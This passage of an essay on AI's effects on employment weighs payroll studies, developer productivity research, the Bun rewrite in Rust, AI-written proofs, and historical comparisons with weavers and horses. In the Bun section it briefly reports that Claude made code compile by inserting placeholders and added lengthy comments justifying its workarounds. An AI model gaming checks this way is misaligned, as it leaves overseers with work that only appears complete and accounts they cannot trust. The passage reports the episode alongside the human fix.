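| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference to the gap, but the test is weaker than it looks. Its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on offices. The timing is better evidence that rates are not the main cause, because the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and while they fell.

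The timing also suggests that over-hiring is not the whole explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It then fell by about another 17 points, which firms reversing a hiring boom would not explain. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the result, and excluding technology firms reduces it only slightly.

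Education is the most serious rival explanation. Allowing for the share of graduates cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three allowances together the margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. They also point out that AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect.

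This is hard to settle with payroll data because there are almost no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where most workers have degrees, employment fell by similar amounts at all levels of exposure, which suggests a problem common to young graduates. But in occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which a problem confined to graduates would not explain. The effect of AI could lie between the larger and smaller figures in the table, or below the smaller one if the other causes were not measured.

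The business cycle is hard to rule out for a different reason. When employers stop hiring for any reason, people who don't yet have a job suffer most. Exposed jobs more often need a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a general hiring slump would show up in exactly this age group. The economists Rodgers and Kassens blame such a slump. The steady employment of older workers doesn't refute this explanation, because older workers depend less on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though the younger group is small and its figures vary a lot.

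The economists also compared exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm at once, such as a lost contract or costlier loans, so it is the study's best check on whether over-hiring by particular companies explains the results. The estimates pointed in the same direction, but their precision varied from sample to sample, and they changed when the economists improved their data processing.

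Another comparison uses records of where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. AI could have caused this pattern, but so could a slump in technology hiring if it happened in the same states as heavy Claude use.

### Payroll figures against a national survey

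ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers reached 13 points in the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, the gap was only about 2 points and could have been zero.

Most of the disagreement comes from a few industries. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the national survey. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs grew faster than unexposed ones in the survey, by about 25 points, while the ADP figures show a small decline. Part of this difference may arise because the Census Bureau changed the survey's weighting in 2024 to allow for migration.

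So the finding is fairly secure for the kinds of offices where people use AI most, but multiplying 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would not give a reliable count of missing jobs. Some of those jobs may also have moved to new, small firms outside the sample.

### Jobs that nobody filled

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit group RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Actual white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that trend. It has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

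The 1.5 million figure counts lost opportunities, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates for telegraph operators do, and both depend on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened. The report's researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, rather than dismissing them. They suspect AI, but also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Over-hiring can explain why employment fell from its peak in 2023, but it does less to explain why employment is below the old trend, unless firms cut too deeply. That trend is a straight line from 2005 to 2019, so it would miss anything else that slowed white-collar growth afterwards, and comparing one total with one trend cannot separate the causes.

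A second figure in the report relates more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the economy it hardly changed. This agrees with the payroll records, but industries that use AI widely may differ from others in many other ways. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that the organization has more than $500 million to spend on helping workers change careers, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

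Call centres are a simpler case, because chatbots can do part of the job. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in 2026, according to official figures reported in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine.

The magazine puts staff turnover at 30% to 45% a year. Even at the lower rate, about 860,000 people leave annually. Employers could have made the whole cut of 106,000 without dismissing anyone, by leaving one in eight of one year's vacancies unfilled. The figures don't show where the people who left went, or whether any of them now design or maintain the chatbots.

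Some people in the trade expected the opposite. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the view that AI was making the industry grow. The example given was American radiologists, whose number has risen by 10% in a decade, although the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once expected machines to replace them. Jobs increase in this way only if demand rises faster than each person's output. Doctors may order more scans when scans become cheaper, but people seldom ring their bank more often because calls have become cheaper to answer.

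### Pay and hours in Denmark and America

Unlike the American researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, knew which workers used AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked the answers to monthly official records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, both for individual workers and workplaces.

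Their method compares changes among people and workplaces that took up AI with changes among those that did not. Interest rates and the business cycle affect both groups, so much of their effect cancels out. The method therefore handles these rival explanations better than a ranking of occupations can. Its weaknesses are that people choose whether to use AI, and that a comparison of workers leaves out anyone who never got a job. The workplace results partly make up for that omission, since a workplace that stopped hiring juniors would eventually record fewer hours. But if juniors are a tenth of the staff and their number falls by a tenth, total hours fall by only 1%.

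Denmark's result may therefore be compatible with the American one. The difference between them is not simply because it was too early to see an effect in Denmark, since the gap in the ADP records was already 13 points over the same two years. Danish employers may have behaved differently, or the American decline may owe more to causes other than AI.

The Danish workers also took on new tasks because of AI, not all of which involve running it. According to a research summary by Humlum and Vestergaard, marketing staff draft advertisements with chatbots and IT support workers use them to solve problems, but teachers use them to detect homework that pupils had AI write. The teachers' task exists only because pupils use AI, and it does not obviously fit the claim that people move on to operating, designing and maintaining machines.

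The evidence on American pay conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but it did so at all ages. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed work. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use Claude most, with no detectable change in employment.

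The lack of an employment effect does not necessarily contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an occupation can stop hiring them and barely change in size. The pay result is harder to accept. It comes mainly from low earners, with a fall of 24.3% among service workers and no significant change among top earners. Edlich and Slok compare averages for 321 occupations, so anything else that slowed pay in lower-paid occupations after 2023 would look like an effect of AI.

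### Twice as many code changes

Software developers were among the first to use AI for most of their work, and their work leaves detailed records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they take effect. It paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

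*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

AI caused only part of this increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. The target and the state of the economy applied to everyone, so this comparison removes most of their influence. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to 1.46 times the earlier level. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, put the average effect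 at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Those methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice. AI probably raised output by less than 50%, and the rest of the doubling came from changes across the company whose separate effects nobody can measure.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also did not later undo a larger share of the changes, but that is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people were now reading less of the code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

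The persons claim holds rather well at this company. The 246 developers who were active at both dates more than doubled their output, so the people who used to write the code were now directing the machine that wrote it. Total output rose 3.1-fold and output per developer 2.09-fold, which implies that about half as many people again were contributing code by the end. Some of them may have been managers returning to programming, since managers' output rose most. There is no sign of a shrinking staff, but this company is growing and may be taking customers from others that are hiring nobody.

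A common explanation for the fall in junior hiring is that AI helps experienced people more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* supports this. It describes an analysis of 30 million contributions to Python programs, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most but only experienced ones became more productive. A study by He and colleagues, however, found no clear difference between junior and senior engineers. The Utrecht analysis covers tools up to about the end of 2024, and later ones may need less expertise. If juniors now gain as much as seniors, a firm that stops hiring them must have some other reason, such as the cost of training them.

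### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far extra code turns into software that people can use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows output after developers had adopted all the kinds of tool in the study, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

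| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links in the process. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and more code does little to replace that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

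A simplified version with two stages shows what this means. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent *r* in the weak-links formula is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Suppose coding and the remaining human work both start at 1. If coding rises to 2.8, output grows by a factor of

((2.8⁻³ + 1)/2)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24.

Even with an unlimited amount of coding, the factor would be only 1.26, so nearly all the benefit of more coding has already arrived. But if people now doubled their reviewing and releasing, output would rise by a further 83%. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the full model has more stages and AI helps at several of them.

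The remaining tasks are probably not the whole explanation. A team that publishes a new version every month makes twelve releases a year however much code goes into each, so counting releases may miss real improvements. Counting lines or commits can overstate improvements, because an AI tool can write more code than necessary. Customer demand may also limit the gains. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

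If reviewing limits output, firms have a reason to hire reviewers, or to automate reviewing as the company in He and colleagues' study did. If instead customers already have as many apps as they want, cheaper code mainly means fewer programmers. The GitHub figures leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and demand for that software could be quite different.

### Which tasks people handed over first

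In programming, AI took over the work in stages. The first popular tool, GitHub Copilot, arrived in June 2022 and suggested the next few words or lines as a developer typed. Later tools edited whole files while the developer watched, and agents that could complete an assigned change alone followed. Adopting only the first kind of tool raised commits by about 40%. Adding the second brought the total increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. These figures strongly support the claim that the takeover happened in stages, although the stages took four years in programming and most of a century in weaving.

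It is less clear that AI first took over the tasks people did least efficiently. Neither study of developers timed the separate tasks before AI, so neither can show whether typing code was the slowest part of the job. Demirer and colleagues instead point to code's regular structure and the large amount of it available for training. A suggested line is also easy to check, because the developer is looking at it and can run the program. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise suggest that AI is taking over the checkable tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, but they have not measured how checkable any task is.

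At the software company, the growth in output was not concentrated in routine work. Developers' output grew 2.6-fold for bug fixes and 2.1-fold for new features, compared with 1.8-fold for changes of all kinds. Maintenance, which includes chores like updating other people's code libraries, grew no faster than average. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by an uncertain 12% in older ones. Old programs often depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, which could explain the difference, but the newer code also used more modern programming languages.

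For other occupations, the best evidence is Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the releases from September 2025 to April 2026 and compared occupations by the share of use in which people handed work over. In occupations where this share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown by about 8 percentage points less since 2022. For workers over 40, the difference was close to zero. Collaborative use had no clear connection with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

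Young people's employment also grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. These occupations include more than routine work in the older sense. A tax code is written down, but applying it to an unusual business takes interpretation that a 1990s program could not supply. Like the main result, this pattern is no longer statistically clear after adjusting for the share of graduates. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on practice, and that finding holds after the same adjustment.

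Of the four meanings of "least efficient", the comparison with a machine fits these results best, as it did for earlier computers. The least skilled workers have lost the most openings, which gives some support to the skill meaning, but only for workers, not for individual tasks. Nobody has recorded which of a junior accountant's tasks AI does now and which it did two years ago. The Index counts conversations, so a task that once took a week can count the same as one that took a minute, and it covers only people who chose Claude.

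## Whether operating, designing and checking will stay human work

People operated, designed and maintained machines like the Linotype and the dial exchange partly because nothing else could. A Linotype could not design a better Linotype, and a dial exchange could not replace its own worn switches. Some machines did check their own work in small ways. From the 1870s many looms stopped by themselves when the weft broke, and the most advanced machinery in Bright's factories corrected its own errors. But each of these devices did only one thing, and engineers had to build each one separately. An AI model that writes code can also be set to design, repair and check code, including the code used to build the next model.

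### A year's programming in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory when they have finished with it. Mistakes in this kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

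Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, then read the resulting guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, in teams where one copy wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and another made corrections. Sumner mostly watched the results and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point Claude got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with placeholders, and added long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He also read much of the code himself and decided when to adopt it.

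Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers a year. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices, so it was cheaper if an engineer costs more than $55,000 a year, not counting Sumner's own time. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result. But Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

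The figure of three years of work is harder to verify because nobody was going to do that work. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old bugs one by one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics in 1932 might have counted the three years as lost employment opportunities, even though no programmer lost a job.

The port is better evidence about operating and checking than about design, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Over a million automatic checks could test whether the new program did it, but 19 faults still got past the tests and the AI reviewers, mostly where the same line of code means different things in the two languages.

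AI has also taken over part of Bun's maintenance. A testing program feeds Bun unusual input day and night and sends any bug it finds to Claude, which writes a fix for people to review. By July this had produced about 15 fixes.

### Proofs in place of reviewers

When AI writes code faster than people can read it, review becomes the bottleneck. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proposed that AI should prove its code correct instead of waiting for people to review it. A small program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow from the previous ones. The AI's error rate does not matter, because the AI has to try again whenever a proof fails.

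Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Few projects had attempted this kind of work because it took experts so long. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 test entry points, input under 64 megabytes, and a model of one kind of chip and operating system. Within those limits the programs will not crash, but they may still do something their users don't want.

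People still had to decide what was worth proving. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to writing specifications, which still takes expertise but much less time than writing proofs.

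How much human work is left depends on the length of the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a 13-million-line computer-checked proof of it with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, a researcher, set the task, and Claude could draw on Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof and on mathematicians' years of work to put that proof into a form a computer could check. Someone who trusts the checker needs to read the theorem and its definitions but not the 13 million lines. A payroll system is a harder case because its specification would have to include the tax rules, the company's contracts and what to do when they conflict.

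### When the ideas come from the machine

Babbage expected his engine to do the adding and mathematicians to choose the formulas. In a November 2026 paper that comes close to reversing that division, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as cables between towns. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that finding such a method had been a major open problem for decades.

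Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument themselves, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers vary in how much of a paper they leave to AI. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related network problem, credits AI only with helping with some proofs and the writing. Both accounts come from the researchers themselves, and nobody else recorded who thought of what.

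Verification may not stay with the researchers either, because AI can supply a proof that a computer checks, even if no person understands it. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some with computer-checked proofs. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that, apparently, almost none of them were yet understood by any human. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked for years on one of the problems, found its proof impossible to read without AI help and asked the model to assemble the main claims for her. AI therefore did part of the explaining too, but if the purpose is for people to understand the mathematics, they have to do the final step of understanding it themselves, however good the machine becomes.

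### Research on AI itself

The history of machines has no close parallel to AI that speeds up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of this at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

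If the 80% holds across that range, AI alone has raised the pace by between 8% and about 150%. Outsiders cannot narrow this estimate much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose methods used to supply 60% of the growth and computing 40%. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve *x* times as fast, where

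0.6*x* + 0.4 = 2, so *x* ≈ 2.7.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so that

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing).

If AI adds only labour, labour has to increase about sevenfold (2.7²). Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

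This model assumes that labour can easily replace computing. With the weak links that Jones and Tonetti assume, even unlimited labour would speed up discovery by only about 35% if computing for experiments stayed fixed. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, weak links must matter less in AI research than in Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy, or AI must be helping researchers get more from each experiment. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

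Cotra describes AI as speeding up researchers, not replacing them, and assumes that their number is still growing at about the old rate. Newspapers followed a similar pattern after the Linotype, when the work grew along with output. But METR's measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers. Deciding which problems are worth studying has no clear answer, so the speed-up is little evidence of whether people or AI will do it.

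All these cases come from software and mathematics, where a computer can test the result quickly, and none involves repairing physical equipment. A model may write the program that runs a data centre's cooling system, but somebody still has to replace a broken pump. The historical claim about maintenance is therefore much more likely to hold for mechanics and electricians than for programmers.

### Leontief's horses

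If machines can also learn to do the operating, designing and checking, the weavers and typesetters may be the wrong precedent. In *National Perspective* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief instead compared workers to farm horses, expecting people's role in production to shrink as the horses' role had when tractors "first diminished and then eliminated" it.

Horses gained from machines for a long time before their numbers fell. Railways replaced them on long journeys but brought passengers and goods that needed carting to and from the stations. Someone writing in 1900 could have pointed to decades of evidence that steam created work for horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century, but only about 3 million by 1960.

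People will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are better at everything, but that does not guarantee them a living. Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or settle 4 complaints in an hour, while a person can do one of either. In the time it takes to settle a complaint, the machine could write five reports and the person only one, so people should handle complaints. But no employer will pay a person more for an hour's work than it costs to have the machine settle one complaint. That limit is $10 when the machine costs $40 an hour, and it drops to $1 if the machine's cost falls to $4 an hour. Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept working, but it did not cover their feed.

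Cheap machines can leave people with very little pay even when they still have plenty of work. In the 1820s, for example, handloom weavers' earnings fell but their number did not.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in 2018 that, unlike horses, "humans have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks". In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out that people can also own machines and vote. These differences are real, but ownership and votes protect people's incomes more than their work, since a person can live on dividends without having a job.

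### New tasks, and how long people keep them

The main reason to expect the historical pattern to continue is the one Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, that new tasks appear and people do them better than machines. History, including the count of new job titles since 1940, is strong evidence that new tasks appear, but it cannot show that people will continue to be better at them than machines.

Daniel Susskind disputes this second premise in *A World Without Work* (2020). He accepts that growth creates demand for new work, but says economists have too readily assumed that people will be best placed to do it. In the past people usually were, because they could learn a new task in weeks or months, while a new machine, such as a loom that changed its own bobbins, could take decades to invent. A general AI model may need only instructions and some examples to do a new task, much as a new employee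 does.

The number of new tasks people have depends on how long they keep each one before machines take it over, as well as on how often new ones appear. If an industry gains 10 new tasks a year and people keep each for 30 years, they will have about 300 such tasks at any time. If they keep each for only 3 years, they will have 30, and new tasks would have to appear ten times as often to make up the difference. A long record of new job titles is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it shows how often new work appears but not how long people keep it. In software, people already seem to keep new tasks only briefly. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers took on much of the extra reviewing within little more than a year.

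*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models the question formally by ranking tasks by complexity and letting machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise indefinitely. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they may fall earlier if automation happens faster than investment in new capital. Two centuries of rising wages fit both scenarios, because machines had not yet reached any limit, so the historical record cannot show how many more complex tasks remain.

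David Autor is more hopeful, arguing in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could help people without the most advanced training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers. He also expects ageing populations to make workers scarce. History gives some support to the first idea, since tools have often let less-trained people do expert work, though often for lower pay. Scarcity is a weaker protection because it can also lead employers to automate, and a shortage of operators was one of AT&T's reasons for buying machines.

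### Remaining tasks and slow firms

The tasks that machines leave to people can become more valuable, as they did for printers who operated the Linotype. Jones uses the same reasoning to explain why AI's effects on the economy may arrive slowly. The evidence supports this reasoning for jobs in which an important task remains, but it doesn't show that such a task will remain. Computers later left printers with very little to do.

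In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo considers the extreme case by assuming that computers can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Under that assumption, people may still have jobs, but their pay cannot rise above the cost of the computing power that would do the same work. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but the assumption needs evidence. The proofs and the Bun port support it for some tasks that a computer can check, but offer much less support for nursing or plumbing.

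Firms may also take decades to adopt what machines can already do, as AT&T did. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimates the effect over ten years by assuming that AI can profitably do about 4.6% of the economy's tasks in that time and saves about 14.4% of their cost:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a productivity gain of less than 1% in total. The arithmetic is sound, but both inputs come from studies of AI up to about 2023. If the share of tasks were five times as large, the gain would be too.

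We cannot infer from the historical record that reorganising work will stay as expensive as it was. Sumner writes that until very recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. The cost of converting half a million lines of code kept such projects in their existing language, much as the cost of changing directories, telephones and buildings protected the jobs of AT&T's operators. AI lowered the cost of converting code, but it does much less to speed up regulators, construction or customers who have to learn a new habit. Slow adoption gives existing workers time to retire or retrain, but it does not determine who eventually does the work.

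### Work kept by law, liability or preference

In *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (2025), Susskind allows that some work might stay with people even if machines could do all of it better. Besides comparative advantage, he considers tasks that customers prefer a person to do and tasks for which a person morally ought to be responsible. People don't have to outperform machines to keep such work. If the law requires judges to be human, for example, people will keep that job until the law changes, whereas a translator who is more accurate than a machine will lose that advantage when the machine improves.

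Liability falls in between. Suppose a machine makes a harmful mistake in one case in 1,000, each mistake costs the company $20,000, and a person who checks every case catches half of them. The check saves an average of

0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $10 a case.

A company will pay $5 for a human check if the check saves it more than $5 on average. Suppose the company is liable for $10,000 per mistake. If the machine improves to one mistake in 10,000, the check saves at most $1, and the company will drop it unless the law forbids that. The saving may be lower because people who rarely see faults lose the skill and attention they need to catch them. Liability therefore keeps people in work only while their checking saves more than it costs. A legal duty can keep a person in place after that, but the person may no longer be able to tell whether the machine is right.

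Rules have delayed machines before. Contracts preserved New York printers' work for a quarter of a century, but they failed once a newspaper could publish without printers. A law that covers a whole country would be harder to escape than a contract in one city, though companies could still move some of the work abroad.

Customers' preference for people over machines has a weaker record of protecting jobs. AT&T's customers got the dial whether they liked it or not, because most had no other telephone company. Preference matters more when customers can choose a human teacher or carer and will pay more for one. Nobody can know yet how many will do so when the machine is much cheaper.

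A rule that requires a person is also a poor guide to how many people will have work. If the law had required a human engineer to approve the new version of Bun, Sumner alone would have met the requirement.
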